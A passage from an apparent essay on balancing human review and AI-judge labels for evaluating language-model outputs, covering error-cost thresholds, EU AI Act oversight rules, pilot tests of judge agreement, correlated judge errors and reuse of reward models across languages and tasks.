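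On the support task, the limit is only $1.20. If a support review costs $1, people should see only the replies with a 50% to 67% chance of being bad. A developer that used the same confidence threshold for both tasks would either send its support reviewers too many replies or let a lot of dangerous medical advice through.

Real reviewers also make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for this by adding r_H, the chance that an item is still wrong after review. Review is then worthwhile only when

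p > r_H + c / L

If 2% of medical labels remain wrong after review, the threshold rises from 1.1% to 3.1%.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) prices each one as a miss if the item really is a problem and as a false alarm otherwise. Suppose the pharmacist is wrong about one reply in ten, whether the reply is good or bad. At the medical prices, the range worth reviewing then shrinks from 1.1%–45% to roughly 1.4%–6%. Above 6%, the developer does better to block the reply without review, because the pharmacist might pass a fault that costs $2,000, while blocking a good reply costs only $40. The developer therefore needs to know how accurate its reviewers are before it sends them the most suspicious items.

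All these thresholds depend on knowing p, and a judge's stated confidence is only an estimate of it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and reports better results on satellite-type images with separate thresholds for different classes. However, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, point out that confidence scores often only need to rank the items correctly, since the developer can then learn from labelled data where to set the threshold. This is still difficult on the medical task, where the developer must distinguish replies with a 0.5% chance of a fault from replies with a 2% chance.

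### Mistakes in training labels

A wrong label on one deployed answer affects whoever receives that answer, but one in training data can affect every similar answer the model gives later. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost (2004), in *Active Learning for Decision-Making*, note that methods for choosing training labels usually assume this wider effect. Kapoor and colleagues include it in their prices by making the total cost of a classifier's errors depend on how many times people will use the classifier.

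Suppose 500 of the labels used to train the invented developer's reward model favor short medical answers without warnings. The model trained with that reward model learns to give such answers, and an extra 0.1% of its medical replies leave out something important. That adds 100 errors a month, which cost $200,000. Over the six months until the next model, the developer loses $1.2 million, or $2,400 for each of those labels. The loss is larger if the developer uses the same reward model for support and the new language, where customers also need to hear about exceptions and deadlines.

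Five hundred random errors in different directions might have done almost no harm. The developer therefore can't judge the harm from an error in a training label by looking at that label alone. The harm also depends on whether many reviewers would make the same mistake, how many outputs the mistake would change, and how long the model will stay in use.

Some training errors change the model but not what the developer does with it. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost tested this with data from a direct-mail campaign, comparing training labels chosen to make the model more accurate with labels chosen to improve decisions about whom to write to. The labels chosen for decisions produced more profit, even though the model was less accurate on average. Deciding whom to write to is much simpler than deciding whether to release a language model, but the same reasoning applies. If a reward model scores the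 better of two answers one point higher when the gap should be two points, the error doesn't matter as long as the developer only needs to know which answer is better.

### Errors that are hard to price

Rare disasters are hard to rank in the table because the developer can't estimate their frequency from ordinary samples. Suppose a particular medical failure would cost $500 million, and the chance of it happening in any month is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Its expected cost is then between $5,000 and $50,000 a month, which could be well below or well above the support task's.

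Small groups can also lose out when the developer compares totals. Errors in the new language cost $6,000 a month and errors in ordinary support cost $20,000, so ordinary support comes first in the table. But the expected loss per reply is 30 cents in the new language and 4 cents in ordinary support. New-language customers bear over seven times the risk per reply and rank lower only because there are fewer of them. If the developer prices errors by lost revenue, customers who spend less will also count for less.

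Some people object to putting any price on breaches of rights. On this view, a hiring system that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity wrongs them even if the employer saves more money than they lose. Raising the price of discrimination wouldn't answer the objection, because any finite price implies that enough savings elsewhere could make discrimination acceptable.

Even ordinary prices are partly subjective. Hu observes that the cost of an error may be clear from the application, but the cost of sending an item to review is generally unknown. Guan and colleagues avoid prices by limiting the share of each class that goes to review and looking for the most accurate system within those limits. With both limits set at 10% on a dataset of German credit records, their method correctly identified 72% of the rarer class, which is usually the more costly one to miss.

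The older method in the comparison uses prices, unlike the newer one, and limits referrals to 10% overall. It identified 47% of the rarer class when both mistakes had the same price, and 83% when missing that class had twice the price of the other mistake. A developer that treats all mistakes as equal because it is unsure of the prices is therefore making an important choice without meaning to.

Limits on review also imply a price. If the developer passes medical replies without review when the chance of a fault is below 2%, it is acting as if a false pass costs $1,100. That number may be easier to defend if someone has written it down. I think this is a good reason to price most errors, but it doesn't answer the objection about rights, and a price for a rare disaster can seem more precise than it is.

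### Should every task get some human review?

One response is to give every task a fixed minimum of human review, whatever its expected value. This minimum enters the budget calculation as a lower limit on each task's review hours.

The best argument for a minimum is that the table can be wrong in ways that only human labels would reveal. If the developer believes new-language errors are rare, it assigns nobody to look for them, finds none, and keeps believing they are rare. Regularly reviewing a few random outputs tests that belief. A minimum also guarantees small groups some review even if larger groups always have higher totals, and it makes it harder for a hurried team to avoid review by entering optimistic guesses in the table.

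The argument against minimums is that they take people away from work where they would do more good. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves that when reviews are limited, the cheapest policy is to review the items with the largest expected savings first and stop when the savings reach zero. At the invented developer's prices, a $22 review of a medical reply with a 2% chance of a fault saves about $17 more than it costs, compared with the best automatic choice, while a $1 support review saves at most 20 cents more than it costs. Moving $1,000 from those medical reviews to support would give up about $780 to gain no more than $200, assuming the reviewers are always right.

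A task can also be risky without being a good place to send reviewers. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on how likely an answer is to be wrong, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, how much it matters and what the review costs. In its test on public data, ranking this way and ranking by risk alone nearly tied on one measure when reviewers could check 20% of answers. The fuller ranking did better on another measure. The idea is sensible, but the test is weak evidence for it because the better result depends on assumptions about which types of error reviewers can act on.

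The disagreement is mostly about large minimums. A random audit of 100 replies a month would cost the developer $100 on the support task and $2,200 on the medical task. These amounts are small compared with the losses in the table, and the developer could easily justify them for the information alone. A rule that people must review 10% of everything would require 50,000 support reviews a month, which would cost $50,000, more than the $20,000 that the support errors cost.

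Small audits don't address the risk of rare disasters, however. To guard against those, the developer may do better to restrict what the model can do without approval.

### What EU law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk but sets no general minimum amount. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must be "commensurate with the risks", the system's autonomy and the context.

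The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its outputs, override them and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising someone's face at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

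Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also stop using a system and notify the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it. They can organise their own resources as they see fit, so a company could use an error-cost table to help decide how many people to assign, but not to justify assigning nobody or assigning people who lack the authority to intervene.

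These rules don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two starting dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses (Annex III) | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products (Annex I) | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

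FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026) gives the original dates. The listed uses include employment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and access to essential services, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. None of the invented developer's four tasks clearly belongs on that list, though its medical service might fall under the product rules if it counts as a medical device.

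A forum post, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, objects that the Act relies on human oversight without evidence that it works. The objection is too sweeping if applied to all human review, but it is fair against a duty that companies could formally meet with tired or poorly informed reviewers. In the invented developer's medical task, a pharmacist who wrongly passes one dangerous answer in ten would let through 20 of every 200, even if the company sent all 200 for review.

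## Testing AI-generated labels on each task

The error-cost table relies on a guess about how often the AI judge is wrong. A developer can measure this instead by collecting a pilot sample for each task.

### Running the pilot

The developer draws the sample at random from what the current model produces on the task. If it picked replies that users had complained about, it would learn the judge's error rate only on those. Sampling from a different model can also give a misleading rate, because a judge's error rate depends on the outputs it labels. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that developers can't in general carry these rates from one AI agent to another.

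At least three people with the right background then label every output, without seeing the judge's answer or each other's. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which people who saw a model's suggested label became more confident and tended to defer to it, but didn't work any faster. Pharmacists who saw the judge's answers would probably defer to them too, making the judge look better than it is.

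The developer should finish adjusting the judge's instructions before the pilot starts. The developer can sensibly build a judge by tuning it against human labels, as Mu and colleagues did, but then needs new human labels to test how the judge handles new answers.

One reviewer per output isn't enough when faults are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 medical replies are faulty, and a pharmacist catches 18 of them but wrongly fails 2% of the good replies, about 20 more. A perfect judge would match only 18 of the pharmacist's 38 fails, so it would seem to miss more than half of the faults. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the general point that error rates measured against imperfect human labels describe a judge's agreement with the labeller, not its correctness. Using the majority verdict of three pharmacists removes most random slips, but not a mistake that all three make.

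### Why high agreement can mislead

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which the judge and the people give the same label. If 2% of medical replies are faulty, a judge that passes everything agrees with the pharmacists 98% of the time but catches no faults. A judge that catches 10 of the 20 faults in 1,000 replies and wrongly fails 20 good ones is more useful, but its raw agreement is only 97%.

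Cohen's kappa is a common measure that allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the people each assigned passes and fails at random, at their usual rates. The people fail 2% of replies and the second judge fails 3%, so p_e is 0.02 × 0.03 + 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.951. This gives the second judge a κ of 0.39, compared with 0 for the judge that passes everything.

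Researchers disagree about whether to use kappa when one label is rare. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) prefers kappa to raw agreement because kappa penalises judges that always give the common answer. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because it can be very low even when raw agreement is high.

Reporting the judge's two kinds of error separately is more useful. Sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs that the judge fails, and specificity is the share of good outputs that it passes. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges tested at Meta on 1,000 answers, 83 of which broke the rules. The last two rows apply the invented developer's prices to these two judges' results.

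| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 | 47 |
| Violations missed | 20 | 36 |
| Good answers wrongly failed | 133 | 69 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 90% |
| Average of sensitivity and specificity | 81% | 75% |
| Cost of errors at medical prices | $45,320 | $74,760 |
| Cost of errors at support prices | $439 | $279 |

Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A, because their goal is to compare models. If one model really breaks the rules more often than another, a judge shrinks the measured gap to

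sensitivity + specificity − 1

times its true size. Judge A preserves 61% of the gap and Judge B only 49%.

If the labels also decide which replies users receive, the developer should multiply the number of each kind of error by what one such error costs. Judge A misses 16 fewer violations than Judge B but wrongly fails 64 more good answers, so it is better when a missed violation costs more than four times as much as a wrongly failed answer. On the medical task, a missed violation costs 50 times as much, so Judge A is better. On the support task, a missed violation costs less than a wrongly failed answer, so Judge B is cheaper. But passing all 1,000 answers would cost only $166 at support prices, less than using either judge, so the developer shouldn't let either one block support replies.

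A developer that knows both error rates can also correct a failure rate measured by the judge, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does with a small human-labelled set.

### How well people agree with each other

Suppose each reviewer labels 90% of replies correctly and their mistakes are independent. Any two reviewers will agree on 82% of replies. Even a perfect judge would agree with any one reviewer on only 90% of replies, and with the majority of three reviewers on about 97%. A judge that agrees with individual reviewers on 82% of replies is doing about as well as another reviewer. The same 82% would be a poor result if the reviewers agreed with each other on 98% of replies.

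A fixed pass mark, such as 90% accuracy, therefore doesn't work across tasks. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) points out that individual people also disagree with the majority, so a developer can't tell whether an AI judge's score is good without knowing what people would score.

Low agreement between people can mean that the instructions are unclear, the reviewers aren't qualified or the question is a matter of taste. Changing the judge won't fix any of these.

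### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with people into a yes-or-no test. They ask whether the judge represents the group at least about as well as one of its members does. They recommend at least three people and say that 50 to 100 outputs are usually enough. The test works as follows:

1. Set aside one person's labels.
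2. For each output, work out what share of the remaining people agree with the judge, and what share agree with the person set aside.
3. Count how often the judge does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's rate is higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, ε. The allowance exists because AI labels are cheaper.
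5. Repeat this for every person, and adjust the results for the number of tests.
6. If the judge beats at least half of the people, it passes.

Suppose three pharmacists label 100 medical replies. The judge is closer than the first pharmacist to the other two on 6 replies, the first pharmacist is closer on 10, and they tie on 84. The judge therefore does at least as well on 90% of replies and the pharmacist on 94%, a difference of 0.04 with a standard error of about 0.04. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With an ε of 0.2, t is (0.04 − 0.2) / 0.04 = −4, so the judge easily passes the test against this pharmacist despite scoring slightly lower. With an ε of 0.1, t is −1.5 and the judge fails at the usual 5% level.

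The suggested allowance, ε, is largest for experts because their labels cost the most. But experts often do the work where mistakes are most serious, so a large allowance is a poor choice for the medical task. Calderon and colleagues say that the choice of ε can also depend on how serious mistakes are. A developer should set ε from its error-cost table before seeing the results.

A pass also doesn't show that the judge can find rare faults. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model which always gave the top score for consistency would pass on one set of summaries they used, because people gave that score 89% of the time. A judge that approved all 100 medical replies would also pass, even if two were dangerous. To prevent this, they suggest giving rare labels more weight. The two dangerous replies would then carry half the total weight, and the judge would fail. But by the researchers'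 formula, the weighted sample would be only as informative as about eight equally weighted labels, so the developer would still know very little about how the judge handles dangerous replies.

The test compares the judge with the people in the pilot, so it can't detect mistakes that both make. It also gives every disagreement equal weight, whether the judge missed a tenfold overdose or a slightly confusing sentence.

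The original test requires the same people to label all the outputs, which is often impractical. Omar and colleagues, three of whom worked on the original, designed a version without this requirement. It repeatedly takes three human labels for each output, replaces one with the judge's label, and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a small margin. In their experiments, about 100 outputs were often enough. They recommend the test only when agreement between people is at least 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, because a judge that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1.

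### How many clean labels are enough?

A judge may make no mistakes in the pilot and still make them later. If its true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n random outputs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n

If people check n outputs and find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. To claim an error rate below 1%, it needs 300 checked outputs with no errors. One error raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no harmful events doesn't prove a treatment is safe, and that researchers need to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

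On the support task, finding no false passes in 300 labels would show that false passes probably cost no more than $10,000 a month (1% of 500,000 replies, at $2 each). On the medical task, with the same result, there could still be up to 1,000 false passes a month, costing $2 million.

| Highest rate of medical false passes to rule out | Possible monthly cost at that rate | Clean labels needed | Price at $22 a label |
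|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,000,000 | 300 | $6,600 |
| 0.2% | $400,000 | 1,500 | $33,000 |
| 0.01% | $20,000 | 30,000 | $660,000 |

These prices cover one pharmacist per reply, and three would cost three times as much. A good judge can also make errors in the sample. If its true false-pass rate were 0.1%, half the rate in the second row, it would make no errors in a sample of 1,500 labels only about 22% of the time.

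Measuring how many of the faults the judge catches is even harder. If 2% of replies are faulty, a sample of 300 contains about six faulty ones. A judge that catches all six could still be missing up to 39% of faults. The developer could create faulty replies, perhaps by deleting kidney warnings from good answers, and see how many the judge catches. This would quickly expose a bad judge, but planted faults may be easier to find than the ones a model makes by itself.

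### The same judge on different tasks

The strongest evidence for testing each task separately comes from Omar and colleagues, who tried 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 95 if each judge used its best instructions. Every judge tried on restaurant reviews passed, but none passed on datasets about persuasion, hate speech or loneliness. Judges can do poorly even on tasks where people agree closely. Human agreement on the loneliness labels was 0.90, but replacing one of three human labels with the best judge's cut agreement to 0.61.

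The results also vary within specialist tasks. Calderon and colleagues found that the models they tested, which are now old, could replace skilled annotators in judging the colours of skin lesions but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied their test to 103 criteria for grading students' answers in economics and medicine. For 90 criteria, at least one combination of model and instructions passed, but only 42% of the 5,787 combinations across all criteria did. With about 56 combinations to try for each criterion, some may have passed by luck, so a developer that picks the best of many judges should confirm the choice on a second sample.

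Judges also have trouble with fine distinctions. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge long research reports. GPT-4.1 picked the better of two reports 92% of the time, but put three in the right order only 47% of the time and four only 33%. The best conventional reward model scored only 68% on pairs, although such models do well on standard tests. Other AI models produced the reference rankings by following detailed grading rules, and people then removed the clearly wrong ones. The scores may therefore overstate how well the judges would match experts.

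Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. The three models averaged 92% on a general set of answer pairs and 71% on a set about safety. Some of the gap may come from the safety labels, since people also disagree about which of two risky answers is worse.

An AI can also match human judgments on average without matching those of every group. Omar and colleagues used a set of safety ratings from people in 13 overlapping groups, defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed on the whole set, but only one passed in every group. The other three failed to match Latinx raters.

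The evidence about languages is more limited. Yi cites a 2023 finding that AI labels can be worse on non-English text, but models have changed a great deal since then, so a developer adding a language needs to run its own pilot.

### Errors that judges share

Some mistakes follow a pattern. For example, conventional reward models tend to favour longer answers, so Liu and colleagues kept the reports in each comparison within about 10% of each other in length. A developer can look for this bias in its pilot by checking whether the judge's mistakes usually favour the longer reply.

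Judges can also favour models that resemble them. If a judge would give the same wrong answer as the model it grades, it marks that answer correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family, and underrated more accurate ones. If the invented developer's judge and medical model share a base model that rarely connects ibuprofen with kidney damage, the judge will tend to pass replies that omit the warning.

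Adding more judges seems like an obvious solution, but it helps much less than the number of judges suggests. Hossain and colleagues measured how strongly judges' errors go together and converted this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges, made by giving each of five small open models two different sets of instructions, had a ρ of about 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. For GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok, ρ was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4. Two judges that are each wrong on 8% of items are both wrong on about 0.6% of items if their errors are independent, and on nearly 5% if the correlation is 0.56.

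Using different companies' models didn't solve the problem, because the leading models' errors were about as correlated across companies as among three models from Google. Mixing leading models with small open ones gave more independent errors, partly because small models make extra mistakes of their own. But on the general test, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok alone.

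*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found an even smaller benefit on questions about how sentences relate to each other, where the 32 judges supplied only about two effective votes. Changing the type of judge may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

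Extra reasoning does not always help either. In *The Differential Reasoning Router*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model check product images at the online furniture retailer Wayfair, with and without extended reasoning. It was right on 69.3% of images with the reasoning and 68.0% without. The two versions were both wrong on about 21% of images, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent.

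Yi takes the opposite approach and automatically accepts a label when two models from different companies agree, assuming their errors are independent. This is more reasonable for Yi's task, copying names and addresses from old medical directories, than for pass-or-fail labels. Two models that misread a name will often misread it differently, but two judges that are both wrong about a pass-or-fail label always agree because there is only one wrong answer. Yi also has people check a random sample of the labels the models agree on, which a developer would need to do for any group of judges.

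### What to do after the pilot

Suppose the hypothetical developer has three people label 300 outputs for each task. The code sample includes only programs that have already passed their tests.

| | Support | Medical | Code | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people (κ) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Faulty outputs, by majority | 15 | 6 | 9 | Unclear |
| Faults the judge missed | 3 | 0 | 4, all security flaws | Unclear |
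| Good outputs wrongly failed | 2 | 3 | 3 | Unclear |
| Decision | Use AI labels | Keep pharmacists involved | Divide the work | Fix the human labels first |

If the judge's errors cost less than human review, even at the upper end of the estimate, the developer should use the AI labels and keep a small random audit. On the support task, the judge's mistakes would cost about $20,000 a month, compared with about $50,000 for passing every reply and $500,000 for having people review every reply at $1 each. With three missed faults in 300, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 2.6%. At that rate, false passes alone would cost about $26,000, so the decision doesn't change.

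If the judge makes no serious errors but the sample is too small for the stakes, the developer should use it to screen outputs, not to replace people. The medical judge missed nothing in the pilot, but false passes could still cost up to $2 million a month. Having a pharmacist read every reply the judge passes would cost about $2.1 million at $22 each, which is more than the false passes could cost. At $5 each it would cost about $485,000, which would be worthwhile if more than about 0.25% of replies were false passes. The pilot was too small to show whether the rate is that high. The developer should buy more labels and meanwhile send pharmacists the replies where a missed fault is most likely or most harmful, such as those about combining medicines.

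When errors are concentrated in one kind of output, people should judge that kind and the AI can judge the rest. The code judge's four misses suggest a false-pass rate of 1.3%, about five times the original guess, and a cost of about $53,000 a month. Code now ranks above support in the error-cost table. Programmers should review code that handles passwords, payments or input from strangers, while the judge checks whether other programs do what the user asked.

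If people don't agree with each other, the developer shouldn't score the judge. The new-language reviewers may be applying different ideas of politeness, or some may not know the language well enough. The developer should look at the replies the reviewers disagreed on, rewrite the instructions or replace reviewers, and run the pilot again on new replies.

Even if that second pilot shows that the judge is bad, having people read everything may cost more than the judge's errors. Suppose the original guess was right and 10% of new-language replies are false passes, costing $6,000 a month. Having people spend six minutes reviewing each reply would cost about $30,000 a month, even at the lowest rate advertised for bilingual experts. It would be cheaper to pay for enough human labels to improve the judge, and then test it on another random sample.

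## When labels from another task or an earlier model still hold

The hypothetical developer has few labels in its new language but thousands of judgments of English support replies, and many more judgments of last year's models. Reusing them costs almost nothing. But the English labels may not suit the new language, and the labels from last year's models may be out of date because the task, the model or the standard has changed.

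### What has to stay the same

A label or reward model carries over to another task if the two tasks have the same kinds of input, the same standard of judgment and the same ways of failing.

The new inputs have to be similar to what the reward model has seen. Labels from English support conversations probably suit English questions about a new product. They are riskier for scoring replies in a language that barely appeared in the model's training text. A reward model produces a score for any text, so the developer gets no warning when the scores become unreliable.

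Two tasks can have similar inputs but different standards. For the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected separate human comparisons for helpfulness and for safety, and trained a reward model on each. Where reviewers had called one answer significantly better, the safety reward model matched their choice in 94.3% of safety comparisons but only 64.6% of helpfulness comparisons. The helpfulness reward model seemed to transfer much better, scoring 80.7% on helpfulness and 89.9% on safety. However, about half of its training data came from safety comparisons and public collections, while only 10% of the safety model's training data was helpfulness data, so the difference may have more to do with the training data than with the tasks.

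A new task can also introduce faults that the old labels don't cover. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which sometimes answered Hindi speakers in English. The reward model was biased towards English answers to Hindi prompts. Labels on English conversations can't correct that bias, because replying in English to an English speaker is never a fault. Meta collected extra comparisons to remove the bias and added examples of the problem to other stages of training. Wrong-language replies fell from 75% to 1.5%.

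Reusing the developer's support labels for its medical task would violate all three conditions. The questions are different, a missing warning matters more than a friendly tone, and a wrong medical answer can cause harm, such as kidney damage, that a support reply can't.

### Moving between languages

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human judgments in one language and used them to improve a model's answers in another. They tested this on summaries in six languages and open-ended chat in three. The reward models either picked the best of several answers or were used to train the model, through reinforcement learning, to write answers that scored higher. For the best language pairs, people preferred the new answers to those the same model gave without the reward model more than 70% of the time.

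Sometimes a reward model from a different language worked better than one from the same language. Wu and colleagues suspect that a reward model learns to overrate particular words in the language it was trained on, so a model writing in Spanish would have little chance to raise its score from an English reward model by using those words. Using the original reward model directly gave an average win rate of 58.8% across 30 language pairs, slightly better than the 57.5% from translating the labels and training a new reward model on them.

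These win rates show improvement only over a model with no preference training, which is a weak baseline. The reward models were also weak, and some of those for chat predicted people's choices less accurately than a rule based only on length. Their accuracy on human judgments was a very poor guide to which ones would most improve a model in another language. All the languages had plenty of text for models to learn from, and Wu and colleagues warn that the pattern might differ for languages with less.

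At least some reward models rank the same answers differently depending on the language. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) translated a request for help hotwiring a car, along with one safe and one unsafe answer, into Hindi and Bodo, a language of north-east India. A public reward model ranked the safe answer higher in English and Hindi, but in Bodo it gave the unsafe answer −2.45 and the safe one −3.64. By the standard reward-model formula, that gap predicts that people would prefer the unsafe answer about 77% of the time. The scores of safe and unsafe answers overlapped heavily across the Bodo test set, so the problem wasn't limited to this one translation.

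Ghosal and colleagues partly fixed the problem by showing the reward model a few labelled examples from related languages, such as Hindi, before each item. This raised one reward model's accuracy in Bodo by about 13%. The method still needs some labelled answers in the smaller language to train the system that chooses the examples.

AI judges can also carry over from one language to another. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a list of narrow questions about qualities such as accuracy and consistency. The judge scored each output from 1 to 10 on every question, and the researchers averaged the scores for each quality. They trained a small predictor on English human labels to turn these averages into a pass or fail, then applied it to other languages without new labels.

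One of their tests was to judge whether summaries were faithful to BBC news articles. The table gives the average of sensitivity and specificity, which would be 50% for guessing.

| Language | Asking the judge directly | Narrow questions, fitted on English labels |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 77.9% | 85.5% |
| French | 74.3% | 82.4% |
| Swahili | 73.0% | 79.0% |
| Thai | 72.6% | 75.1% |
| Arabic | 69.7% | 74.6% |
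| Hindi | 68.0% | 70.0% |
| Burmese | 70.2% | 67.7% |
| Amharic | 54.7% | 64.7% |

The English labels helped in every language except Burmese. But the judge's accuracy still differed by 21 points between Spanish and Amharic, so a developer that knew only the Spanish result would badly misjudge the Amharic one.

*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in one language also improves models in others. The effect is strong for languages with a lot of text and weaker for Swahili and Telugu, where training in the language itself helps more. English often isn't the best language to start from. For two of the models tested, training in Bengali improved performance in Chinese more than training in any other foreign language did. If the invented developer has labels in several languages, it shouldn't assume its English ones are the most useful.

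### Other subjects and harder problems

A reward model that does well on one subject can be nearly useless on another. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists results for a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, on a benchmark designed to catch reward models that judge by style. The model picked the better answer 91.9% of the time on safety, 54.7% on maths and 53.2% on code. It scored 96.1% on the reasoning part of an older benchmark. A developer that checked only the older benchmark might have used this model for code, where it did barely better than chance on the stricter benchmark.

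Reward models for code seem to transfer better between similar programming languages. *Themis* (2026) reports that models trained on Python transfer better to other languages that check data types while a program runs, and models trained on Java transfer better to languages that check them beforehand. Training on all the languages together worked best.

The most encouraging results concern transfer from easier problems to harder ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used competition maths problems graded by difficulty from 1 to 5. They trained reward models only on levels 1 to 3, then used them to score solutions at every level. The reward models scored each step as well as the final answer for correctness.

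A 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of a test set covering all five levels when one of these reward models helped choose among 1,024 attempts at each problem. Without a reward model, the best result for a model of that size trained on the easy problems was 46.0%, achieved by taking the most common answer among 256 attempts. Some of the improvement could come from the extra attempts. In another experiment, a smaller model trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model for easy problems solved 34.0%. Models of the same size trained to imitate solutions from all five levels solved at most 31.4% when they gave a single answer.

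These models are weak by current standards, but the reason the method worked still applies. A hard maths solution contains many of the same kinds of steps as an easy one, and an algebra mistake is wrong at any level of difficulty. Labels on questions about one medicine, however, are little help with questions about a patient who takes five, because the dangerous faults often involve interactions between medicines.

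### Blending a related task with fresh labels

A developer can usually use a related task's result without trusting it completely. Partial pooling, a statistical method, blends that result with a few fresh labels and gives more weight to whichever is more precise.

Suppose the invented developer has replaced its new-language reviewers and rewritten their instructions, so that they now agree with each other. English labels suggest that its AI judge is 90% accurate. In the developer's experience, accuracy typically differs by 5 points from one language to the next. When the developer checks the judge against 50 fresh labels in the new language, the judge gets 39 right, or 78%. That is worrying, but three more right answers would have made it 84%.

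The precision of an estimate is 1 / s², where s is its standard error, the typical size of its error. For the English result, s is the 5-point difference between languages, so its precision is 1 / 0.05² = 400. For the fresh labels,

s = √(0.78 × 0.22 / 50) = 0.059

which gives a precision of about 291. The blended estimate is the average of the two results, weighted by precision:

(400 × 0.90 + 291 × 0.78) / (400 + 291) = 0.85

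The judge is therefore probably about 85% accurate in the new language. The blended estimate has a standard error of 1 / √691, or 3.8 points, which gives a 95% range of about 77% to 92%. The fresh labels alone would give a range of about 67% to 89%. The English figure also has some sampling error, but if it came from 300 labels, including that error hardly changes the answer.

The result depends heavily on how much languages usually differ. The table shows the blended estimate if the fresh labels keep showing 78%.

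| Fresh labels | Languages typically differ by 2 points | By 5 points | By 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89% | 85% | 81% |
| 200 | 86% | 81% | 79% |
| 500 | 84% | 79% | 78% |

A developer that has already tested its judge in several languages can calculate the typical difference from those results. Otherwise it has to use a figure from another study. In Sheth and colleagues' summary test, the English-fitted judge's scores have a standard deviation of about 7 points across the eight languages. In another of their tests, limited to German, French, Spanish and Hindi, the figure is about 2 points. It would be a mistake to choose 2 points because those well-known languages are similar if the new language has as little training text as Amharic.

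Blending also overstates a bad judge's accuracy. If the true accuracy is 78%, the blended estimate is 7 points too high, and the new-language customers are the ones harmed. The developer should therefore check whether the fresh result is plausible before blending. A 12-point gap is about 1.6 times the gap that the two sources of error would typically produce together, so it could easily be chance. If the fresh labels had shown 60%, the gap would be about 3.5 times the typical size, and the developer should stop using English as a guide and buy more labels.

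Missed faults and wrongly failed replies need separate blends because they have different consequences and may transfer differently. If a fault doesn't exist in English, such as using the wrong form of "you" with an older customer, there is no English result to blend.

### Why labels age

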